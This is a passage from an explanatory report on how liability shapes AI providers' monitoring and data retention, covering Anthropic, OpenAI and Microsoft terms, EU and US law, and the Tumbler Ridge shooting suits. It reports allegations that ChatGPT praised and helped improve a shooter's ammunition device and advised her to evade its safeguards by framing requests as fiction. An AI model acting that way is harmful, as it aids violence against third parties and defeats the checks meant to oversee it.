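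The Stack reports that Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described the plan the day after OpenAI's announcement and said that Anthropic had been working on it with more than 100 customers. Anthropic can't have organised that in a day, so the plan must predate OpenAI's announcement, though competition may have hastened Anthropic's announcement or the temporary return of ZDR. The customers it consulted were unusually powerful, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider globally important. Help Net Security points out that this was a self-selected group of large buyers, not a survey of the market.

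Smaller customers gained less. In late November, Anthropic still required 30 days' retention by default, including for the newer Fable 5.2. It offered ZDR for a limited time to eligible customers for their "own internal business applications", and reserved the right to withdraw it. Some companies with products built on Claude could extend ZDR to their business customers if Anthropic agreed. The household-advice app from the earlier example seems to qualify for neither arrangement, because its subscribers are consumers. EFS entered public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

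### Was liability a motive?

Anthropic said it required retention for safety and security, and did not cite liability. Some details of the policy fit those reasons better than a general fear of lawsuits. The suits over violence and suicide described earlier mostly concern consumers' conversations, but Anthropic's June policy changed nothing for consumers. The policy also applied only to the strongest models, although someone can plan a poisoning with a much weaker one.

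A legal motive is still possible, since a provider's liability for a major cyberattack would probably also be greatest for its strongest models. But stored logs can help either side in court, so a provider worried about lawsuits might equally have preferred zero data retention. Fear of liability could explain either the June policy or the September retreat, so neither decision is good evidence of that fear. Internal legal advice or testimony from the decision-makers would be better evidence.

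### How contracts move liability

Providers' contracts already place much of the responsibility on the customer, whoever stores the data. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account. It has to follow the usage policy, ensure that its users do too, and answer reasonable requests for information about who it is and how it uses the service. It also has to decide whether an output needs human review before anyone relies on it.

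Under the terms, neither company has to pay the other more than the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, and neither can claim for lost profits or other indirect losses. The main exception is indemnities, which have no cap. Anthropic indemnifies customers against claims that their authorised use of its services infringes someone's intellectual property. Customers indemnify Anthropic against claims over the data they supply and over any use by them or their users that violates the usage policy.

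Suppose the household-advice app runs on a provider's model under terms like these, and has paid $200,000 in fees over the past year. The poisoned spouse sues the provider and wins $5m. Because the subscriber violated the usage policy, the provider can ask the app company for the full $5m. If the spouse sues the app company instead, the provider's indemnity doesn't help, because it covers only intellectual property claims. The app company might argue that the provider broke their contract by supplying a badly safeguarded model, but it could recover at most $200,000.

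The provider's claim for indemnity isn't certain to succeed. Anthropic's terms withhold the indemnity to the extent the underlying claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. Ordinary negligence isn't on the list, but courts often read an indemnity narrowly when a company uses it to cover its own negligence.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement was broader, requiring the customer to indemnify OpenAI against any third party's claim related to the customer's application, whether or not anyone had broken a rule. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, now also makes customers responsible for the actions of their AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and for supervising those agents in proportion to the possible consequences.

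These clauses give the customer a reason to monitor. They also give the provider a reason to leave the monitoring to the customer, if it expects the customer to be able to pay.

### Microsoft's copyright commitment

Providers can also use their indemnities to influence how customers behave. OpenAI won't cover a copyright claim if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant filters and safety features. Microsoft has published the most detailed conditions of this kind.

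In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend businesses that used its Copilot assistants if they were sued for copyright infringement, and to pay any judgment or settlement. That November, it renamed the promise the Customer Copyright Commitment and extended it to Azure OpenAI, the service businesses use to build their own products on OpenAI's models. In *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, Microsoft executives Smith and Nowbar explain that some customers were worried about lawsuits and that Microsoft thought a company charging for a product should stand behind it. They add that customers must use Microsoft's safeguards to be covered, "creating incentives for everyone to better respect copyright concerns". Unlike in the retention dispute, the company here openly says that it is using liability to encourage precautions.

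Copilot's safeguards are fixed, but Azure customers can change many of theirs. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* therefore lists what an Azure OpenAI customer has to do to keep its protection:

| What the customer's product does | What Microsoft requires |
|---|---|
| Anything | Standing instructions telling the model to avoid copyright infringement. Tests for the reproduction of other people's content, action on any significant continuing problem, and a written report |
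| Generates text, such as journalism | Also, filters that block known protected text and attempts to jailbreak the model |
| Generates code | Also, a filter that blocks jailbreaks, and one that either blocks known protected code or labels it. If it only labels the code, the customer has to obey the licence cited |
| Generates images or transcribes speech | Nothing more |

A news publisher that builds a writing assistant would therefore write the standing instructions, test the assistant and turn on both text filters. One optional feature shows readers text before the filter has finished checking it. If the filter later flags a passage as protected, Microsoft won't cover that passage. When Microsoft adds a requirement for an existing product, the publisher normally has six months to comply.

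The publisher keeps its test report unless someone sues, when it must give the report to Microsoft and demonstrate that it met every requirement. None of the listed requirements obliges the publisher to let Microsoft store its prompts or let Microsoft employees read them. The commitment therefore comes close to what business customers want, which is to keep their own records and have the provider check them only when there is a claim.

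If the publisher has a 1% chance each year of losing a $2m copyright suit, protection against that loss is worth $20,000 a year, not counting legal costs. The publisher will keep the safeguards on unless the staff time, slower responses and wrongly blocked text cost it more than that. A start-up with only $300,000 to lose would value the same protection at $3,000 a year, so the financial incentive is weakest for companies that couldn't pay a judgment.

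The commitment also reduces the problem Arlen identified. A test report showing that the assistant sometimes copies articles would help a copyright owner who sues, which is ordinarily a reason not to run the test. Under the commitment, a publisher that tests its product and fixes what it finds can pass the cost of a lawsuit to Microsoft, while one that never tested has to pay that cost itself.

All of this depends on whether customers can meet the conditions. Directions on Microsoft, an independent analyst firm, predicted that few would (2025). Cherry, an analyst there, warned that the condition that customers use only material they have the right to use could be a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for Microsoft (Directions on Microsoft, 2023). Many people don't know when they have that right. The publisher also can't be sure its records are good enough until someone sues it.

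The protection is also narrow. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* says Microsoft wouldn't cover, for example, a logo that accidentally resembles an existing trademark. The commitment also wouldn't help an app company whose subscriber poisoned someone. A provider could offer an indemnity for injuries on similar terms, perhaps to app companies that verify their subscribers' identities and act on every alert. But it would be insuring against strangers' crimes, which are harder to filter out than copied text and could cost far more.

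### Can customers police themselves?

Customers that take over the monitoring need staff to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security points out about regulated firms that adopt EFS. A large bank has security analysts on duty all night, but a five-person app company may not see a Friday evening alert until Monday morning, by which time the attack could be over.

Even an expert company can fail to notice misuse of its own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at Anthropic's suppliers exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential that gives software access to a model. They used Anthropic's models for things outside their assigned work. The flaw remained open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company in April 2026, and Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes. If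 a leading AI developer can miss such misuse, a hospital can too, but the incident gives the hospital little reason to trust the provider instead.

Some customers would rather not know about misuse. A marketing agency that finds its biggest client using its AI tool to write fake reviews has to choose between reporting the client and keeping the revenue. If liability depends on what the agency knew, it might also be safer without alerts. Sometimes the customer itself is committing the crime, and an alert sent only to that customer just prompts it to be more careful.

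Providers haven't left enforcement entirely to customers, even those that want sole responsibility for their own conduct. Anthropic still applies its usage policy, its checks on each request and its enforcement systems to customers with zero data retention. OpenAI plans to receive the type and severity of each alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against an account.

### Stolen credentials

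Self-policing is particularly weak when a thief uses the customer's account. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials, whose use is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Each of the thief's requests may look like ordinary work, and a customer that thinks its own staff sent them has no reason to investigate.

The customer has some advantages over the provider, such as knowing that an employee is on holiday when the employee's key is in use at three in the morning. But it sees only its own account. Pogorelec describes an operation that targeted about 50 organisations, in which one AI agent delegated parts of the attack to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. If an attacker spreads its work across the accounts of ten customers, each may see only a slight increase in traffic. A provider that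 can compare the accounts has a better chance of recognising a single attacker, but keeping each customer's records in a separate store weakens that ability.

Contracts can make the customer pay for this weakness. Anthropic's terms require a customer to report a compromised account promptly and make it responsible for "all activity under its account", so it would probably owe the fees for a thief's usage. It is less clear whether the customer would also have to indemnify Anthropic for the thief's crimes, because the indemnity clause covers use by the customer and its users, and a thief may be neither.

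### What a contract can't change

The poisoned spouse never agreed to these terms, so the cap on damages doesn't limit what the spouse can claim from either company.

The indemnity is also worth only as much as the customer can pay. If the spouse wins $5m from the provider and the app company has $300,000, the provider can recover at most $300,000 and must pay the other $4.7m itself, so it still has a strong reason to watch the app's traffic. If the customer were a large bank, the provider could expect to recover the whole $5m and would have much less reason to watch.

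The large, regulated firms that argued for customer control therefore have the strongest case for it. They can afford staff to review alerts, their regulators already inspect them, and they can compensate victims if they fail. The case is weaker for a small app company serving anonymous consumers, which may have neither the staff to catch a dangerous subscriber nor the money to compensate the victim. If providers offer every customer the same privacy, they will have little information about some of the customers whose mistakes they are most likely to pay for.

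## What current law requires providers to watch for and act on

A provider has to check what the law requires of it before it leaves monitoring to its customers. A law can require a provider to look for misuse or malfunction, to keep records of how people use its models, or to act on what it finds, such as by warning the police. Many laws impose only one or two of these duties. For instance, a company might have to report a crime it discovers but not have to search for crimes.

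Few current laws require a provider to look through its users' conversations. Most of the pressure to do so comes from the risk of having to pay damages, which is about to grow in the EU.

### The EU's new product liability rules

EU Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. Individuals, but not businesses, can claim for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal files.

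Liability is strict, but the claimant still has to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires. The poisoned spouse would face two difficulties. First, the Directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so the provider could argue that its model only supplied information, as a chemistry textbook does. The spouse would reply that the defect was in the software, which should have detected the danger and refused to answer. Second, the court would consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, and the provider would argue that this doesn't include planning a murder. It's unclear how courts will decide either point. If the spouse did prove that a defect helped cause the injury, the subscriber's crime would not reduce the provider's liability to the spouse.

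Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product into circulation. The new Directive removes that defence for defects in software, including missing safety updates, while the product remains within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, so a provider that runs a model on its own computers keeps control. If criminals discover a new jailbreak six months after release, the provider can't rely on the tests it ran before launch. A provider that fails to look for jailbreaks may have to pay for injuries it could have prevented, even though the Directive doesn't order it to look.

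A provider still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so a provider can't use this defence just because its own staff never investigated. Under knowledge-based liability, however, not investigating can protect a firm.

Under the Directive, a court can also order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. The disclosure must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a case is so technical that a defect or causal link would be excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either or both, provided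 the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose the spouse finds part of a conversation about garden chemicals on the subscriber's phone, and a court orders the provider to produce the rest. If the provider has the logs and withholds them, it faces the presumption of a defect. If it deleted them after 30 days, before anyone complained, it would probably avoid that presumption, because the order covers only evidence the defendant has and the Directive doesn't require anyone to keep logs. But the spouse could still rely on the rule for highly technical cases, and the provider would then have no record to show that its model had answered safely.

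These presumptions could weaken the incentive to avoid keeping records. In the earlier strict-liability example, the provider monitored only if victims could trace more than 64% of harms without its logs. Each presumption that helps claimants who lack logs moves the actual share closer to that threshold. But no presumption establishes which company's model the subscriber used, so the spouse still has to know that.

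The Directive covers defective products, so a claim that a company behaved carelessly depends on national law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed common rules for such claims against AI companies, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Logs and incident reports under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring providers to monitor usage. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or serves as a safety component of a medical device. The duties fall mainly on whoever supplies the finished system, often a company that has built on someone else's model. The household-advice app would probably not count as high-risk.

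A high-risk system must record events automatically, so that someone can later identify when it became dangerous. The supplier and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't require the company behind the underlying model to keep a copy. A bank that uses an AI model to assess borrowers could therefore have zero data retention (ZDR) with the model's provider and still comply, if the bank or the supplier of its lending software keeps the required records.

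The supplier must also carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing information about how the system performs throughout its life. The information can come from deployers, and the effort should be proportionate to the risk. For the lending software, the supplier might check whether error rates have risen for some groups of applicants, but it wouldn't have to read the bank staff's conversations for signs of crime. Deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions and tell the supplier about risks they find.

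A serious incident is one in which a system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Once a supplier becomes aware of a serious incident, it normally has up to 15 days to report it to a national regulator, but only 10 if someone died and two if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted. Not knowing about an incident can delay the deadline, but it protects the supplier less than it would under a reporting rule alone, because the supplier also has a duty to monitor.

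These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. They must assess and reduce large-scale risks, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report. A developer that learned someone had used such a model to plan a fatal poisoning might have to report it, but the report would go to regulators after the death.

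The Digital Services Act comes closest among EU laws to requiring a warning before harm occurs. A company that hosts users' content must promptly tell the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor on such companies. It is unsettled whether a chatbot provider counts as a host for its users' conversations.

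### What American statutes require

American federal law on child sexual abuse material separates the three duties most clearly. An online provider that actually knows of apparent material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse. It must then preserve the contents of the report for a year. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1m after that. But the law expressly doesn't require providers to monitor users or search for the material.

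Not requiring companies to scan has a constitutional advantage. If the government compelled companies to search everyone's files, a court might treat the searches as the government's own, which would normally require a warrant, and exclude what they found from a criminal trial. A voluntary search by a private company avoids most of that problem. The law therefore depends on companies choosing to scan, as OpenAI does even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because a company that never scans has far less to report.

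Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, come closer to requiring providers to monitor conversations. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing these chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. To do that, the operator's software has to examine messages as they arrive, but the model itself can do this without any employee reading them. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made, without identifying users, so they need to keep a count even if they don't keep the conversations.

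Under SB 243, a "referral" means giving the user details of a crisis service. It doesn't require the operator to tell the police, a doctor or a parent. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, explicitly requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. Neither law requires operators to warn a third party whom a user threatens.

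California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But the law is about catastrophes, which it defines partly as events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1bn in damage, so a planned poisoning or school shooting would probably fall outside it.

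A broader bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective design or inadequate warnings. A developer would be more exposed to liability if it should have known of a danger, which would give it a reason to look for dangers. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, as will the RISE Act, which would protect some developers from lawsuits.

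| Law | Duty to look | Duty to keep records | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | None, though the manufacturer may pay for defects it missed | None, though courts can order disclosure of existing records | None, though a missing safety update can make the manufacturer liable |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Collect and analyse data on performance | Keep logs for at least six months | Report serious incidents to a regulator |
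| AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Assess large-scale risks and keep track of serious incidents | Document serious incidents | Report serious incidents to regulators |
| US law on child sexual abuse material | None | Preserve reported material for a year | Report known material |
| California's SB 243 | Recognise users who express suicidal thoughts | Count crisis referrals | Refer the user to a crisis service |

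None of these American laws clearly requires a provider to tell the police about a user who seems to be planning a shooting. Victims of an attack in Canada have asked an American court to rule that ordinary negligence law imposes that duty.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

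OpenAI has acknowledged much of what it knew before the shooting. Newsday reports that in June 2025 the company flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for discussions of violence against others. It considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), decided the activity didn't meet its threshold, and banned the account for violating its usage policy. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, adds that Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it learned of that account only after the shooting.

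OpenAI had therefore looked for misuse without being legally required to, and had acted on what it found. But the ban achieved little, because Van Rootselaar kept her access to ChatGPT and OpenAI lost track of a user it had already identified as a possible danger.

After the shooting, OpenAI told the police about the accounts. In late February, it told the Canadian government that it had made its referral criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to reveal a target, a method and a time. It said it would have referred the June account under the new criteria. By April, according to Newsday, it also said it had improved how it assesses threats and detects people who return after a ban. Bond quotes its published policy at the time, which was to notify the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

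The new criteria should catch more people like Van Rootselaar, but they should also produce more false alarms. The change is hard to attribute to the lawsuits, because OpenAI announced it before the first one was filed, while Canadian ministers were demanding an explanation. The company may well have expected to be sued, but political pressure and damage to its reputation are at least as plausible explanations.

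In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement to the account". An apology isn't an admission that the law required a warning. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old girl who suffered a catastrophic brain injury in the shooting, filed the first claim on 9 March 2026. They told the British Columbia Supreme Court that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass-casualty attack, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). In April, lawyers for Gebala and the families of six people killed at the school sued in federal court in San Francisco. Their claims include negligence,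 defective product design, and aiding and abetting the shooting.

Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. The provincial government sued on 21 September. According to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), Eby blamed OpenAI for the September suits because it had walked away from mediation.

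The most serious allegation concerns who decided not to call the police. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, Bond reports. The September complaints allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. One plaintiff alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and Altman ratified it, but only "on information and belief", meaning without direct proof. British Columbia also alleges that company leaders rejected an internal recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

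OpenAI denies this account. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations considerations play no part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon didn't say whether the investigators had recommended a referral. Whether they had matters more to the negligence claim than Lehane's role, because a company that overrules its own experts has a harder time showing that it took reasonable care, whoever overruled them.

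Gebala's American suit also asks the court to order OpenAI to keep out anyone whose account it has closed for violent misuse, and to alert the police whenever its systems identify someone who poses a "real-world risk of violence". Newsday doesn't describe how OpenAI would keep banned users out. OpenAI would probably need to verify users' identities or compare new accounts with banned ones, and either would mean collecting more information about everyone. The requirement to alert the police could instead weaken monitoring, because OpenAI could reduce the number of reports it owed by making its systems less sensitive.

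Some people who criticise the decision still think that legislatures should set the rule. The Prince Albert Daily Herald opinion article *When ChatGPT becomes your therapist* argues that nobody can blame a company for "acting like a company in the absence of law". Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only people who profit from the technology are examining the safety systems. He thinks the law should require AI companies to report violent threats.

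### The comparison with psychotherapists

American law doesn't generally require people to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969, a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police questioned him and let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed her. In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that a mental health professional with good reason to believe that a client seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person, such as warning them or notifying the police (Fortune, 2026). Most American states now recognise some version of this duty.

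Whether a similar duty would encourage AI providers to monitor depends on its wording. The 1976 ruling covered therapists who knew of the danger or should have recognised it by the standards of their profession. Under that rule, a provider couldn't protect itself by ignoring the conversations its systems flagged. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. If a version for AI depended on what employees had actually read, a provider could reduce its legal risk by employing fewer reviewers.

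According to Lawfare, the *Tarasoff* duty could be adapted to cover AI companies that determine that a user is seriously dangerous, but it should be limited based on the nature of the relationship and the reliability of the company's information. A therapist has professional training, meets the patient and can ask what a remark meant, while a provider's reviewer sees a transcript from a stranger, who may be writing a novel. Yet the provider has an exact record of what the user wrote, and OpenAI had already judged Van Rootselaar's account serious enough to ban. A duty limited to accounts that trained staff have reviewed and closed for planning violence would affect far fewer innocent people than a duty to report every flagged account.

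The plaintiffs may have more trouble showing there was an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the local police or parents, because the offender hadn't threatened an identifiable person. If Van Rootselaar never named her school or anyone in it, OpenAI can cite *Thompson*. The plaintiffs can respond that telling the RCMP about one named user is much easier than warning a whole neighbourhood.

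A stalking case in California fits *Tarasoff* better. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports on a woman, identified as Jane Doe, who alleges that OpenAI once deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She says the company knew he was dangerous but failed to warn the people named in his chats or suspend his access. If that's true, OpenAI had the names of possible victims in its records.

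Canadian law might also apply to Tumbler Ridge. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to reveal a client's plans to attack women in Vancouver, even though legal privilege covered them. The Court considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, how serious the harm would be, and whether the danger was imminent. Because the test includes groups, it would help the plaintiffs if the chats pointed to the school. But the Court only decided when someone is allowed to break confidentiality, and did not decide whether they are ever required to.

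Besides alleging a duty to warn, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT itself made the attack more likely, and a company that helps to create a danger can't claim to be a bystander. Mother Jones, an American magazine, cited unnamed sources in reporting that ChatGPT called an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made "super cute" and later advised her on how to improve it (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). In another report, the magazine said that ChatGPT advised her to evade its safeguards by describing her scenarios as fiction.

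The two theories would give providers different incentives. If courts hold OpenAI liable for what ChatGPT said, other providers have a reason to train their models to refuse and to check each request as it arrives, neither of which requires storing conversations. If courts hold it liable for failing to call the police, providers have a reason to hire more reviewers and keep the evidence those reviewers need. They might also report people too readily, as banks do when they fear fines.

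### OpenAI's grounds for dismissal

OpenAI's main argument so far is that the Tumbler Ridge cases belong in Canada. American courts can decline a case if a foreign court is much better placed to hear it. In a motion on 2 September, OpenAI argued that the victims, police officers, mental health providers and school officials are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel their evidence (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). It also argued that the cases involve the province's own policies on policing, mental health treatment, firearms and schools (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

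These witnesses matter because the plaintiffs have to prove causation. The shooting came eight months after the ban, and a court would have to ask what the RCMP would have done with a report in June 2025. A referral might have saved eight people if officers would have taken away her access to guns, but it might have changed nothing if they would have visited once and closed the file. On the other hand, the people who made the referral decision worked for OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco.

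British Columbia has weakened OpenAI's argument for moving the cases there by suing in California itself. OpenAI had cited the province's interest in understanding the tragedy as a reason for the move, but the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give it the shooter's chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

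A dismissal on these grounds would leave open whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. The company has contested that duty more directly in the Florida State University case. Its other argument there, that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, since it had flagged the shooter's account and considered calling the police. Monitoring has therefore weakened one of OpenAI's defences, which is the problem Arlen's theory predicts.

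### The December ruling on the chat logs

In the latest ruling, on 3 December 2026, District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI and Altman had tried to keep sealed. The Canadian Press reports that Corley set 8 December as the release date and allowed only narrow redactions, mainly for advice on making explosives and other weapons. She didn't decide whether OpenAI should have warned anyone.

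OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. No one in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in the month since the motions began. Corley also refused to remove possible sexual content, because a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". That suggests the court will examine the model's answers as well as the decision not to call the police.

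Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. That federal law restricts when online services can disclose their users' messages, but lets them voluntarily warn American authorities in an emergency that threatens someone's life. The finding is narrower than a ruling that the Act never covers chatbots. Such a ruling could leave chatbot companies outside the duty to report child sexual abuse material, because that duty takes its definition of a provider from the same group of laws. OpenAI accepts that it has to report such material, though a less cooperative company might dispute it.

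The ruling gives other providers an example of a company's stored records becoming public despite its objections, and they can expect lawyers to ask for similar logs. But the conversations were those of a dead user who committed murder, so a court wouldn't necessarily publish an innocent person's chats.

### The state lawsuits of October 2026

State governments can also hold providers to what they tell the public. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states coordinated the suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had brought a similar case in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims. James Gates, the survivor of the alleged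 poisoning, and three other private plaintiffs also sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They say, for example, that the products encouraged violence or suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and failing to check users' ages. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tested AI agents that act on their own.

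State claims over misleading statements avoid some of the difficulties in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The state has to show that what OpenAI told consumers was false or misleading, but it usually doesn't have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to a particular victim or that a call to the police would have prevented a death. If a provider promises to notify the police of credible threats and then doesn't, a state could use that promise against it, even though no statute required the promise.

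A provider can respond by monitoring to the standard it has promised, or by promising less. Promising less is cheaper, but it's difficult for a company that wants parents and schools to trust its product. To treat children differently, a provider also has to identify them, for instance by checking identity documents or analysing conversations for signs of age. This creates a further conflict in the claims about children, because the states want OpenAI to identify children more reliably while collecting less of their data. A provider can satisfy both demands only if it checks a user's age and then deletes most of the data it used.

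## Whether liability leads firms to monitor: evidence from online platforms

The lawsuits against AI providers are too new to show how liability changes providers' behavior, but online platforms have a longer record. Since the early 1990s, courts and legislatures have repeatedly changed websites' liability for users' posts, and researchers have studied how some websites responded.

### Two libel cases and Section 230

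CompuServe, an early online service, carried an outside company's newsletter called Rumorville. A competitor of the newsletter sued CompuServe for libel. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York compared the service to a bookshop, which is liable for a libellous book only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel. CompuServe won because it hadn't reviewed the newsletter before publication.

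Its rival Prodigy marketed itself to families. It had rules on what users could post, software that screened messages for offensive words, and "board leaders" who could delete messages. In 1994, an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state court held that Prodigy's control over its message boards made it a publisher, like a newspaper, and therefore responsible for the message whether or not it had known about it. (The brokerage really was fraudulent, and its founder, Jordan Belfort, later went to prison.)

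The two rulings favoured the service that didn't monitor content. Monitoring hurt Prodigy more than it hurt the securities firm in Arlen and Kraakman's example. The firm's recordings only made it easier to prosecute, whereas moderating some messages made Prodigy legally responsible for all of them.

Congress removed this penalty in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under the law, as quoted by Reason, an online service is not treated as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. A second provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the immunity applies even after a victim has told the service about a post. Section 230 doesn't cover federal criminal law or intellectual property, but for most other claims a platform isn't liable for what its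 users post, whether it misses the material or finds it and leaves it up.

In the earlier example, monitoring saves a provider money only if the provider pays for more than 40% of the harm. Section 230 cut the platforms' share to roughly zero for most claims, and the largest ones moderated anyway. According to Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz's *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2024), YouTube had banned hate speech by 2006, Facebook by 2012 and Twitter in 2015. By 2019, Facebook relied on about 15,000 moderators worldwide (Heldt, *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, 2019). Platforms want to keep advertisers and users, and they operate in countries without Section 230. A firm may therefore monitor for reasons other than fear of being sued.

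### Copyright and *Cox v. Sony*

Copyright has its own rules. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 offers online services a safe harbour. A website that stores users' material isn't liable for their infringements if it removes material when a copyright owner complains and has a reasonable policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. This system, known as notice and takedown, is optional, but a website that opts out may have to defend itself in court.

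The statute expressly doesn't make the safe harbour depend on monitoring or searching for infringement. But a website can lose its protection if it leaves up an infringement that it knows about or that is obvious. Having employees browse the uploads therefore creates a risk that a website can avoid by waiting for complaints.

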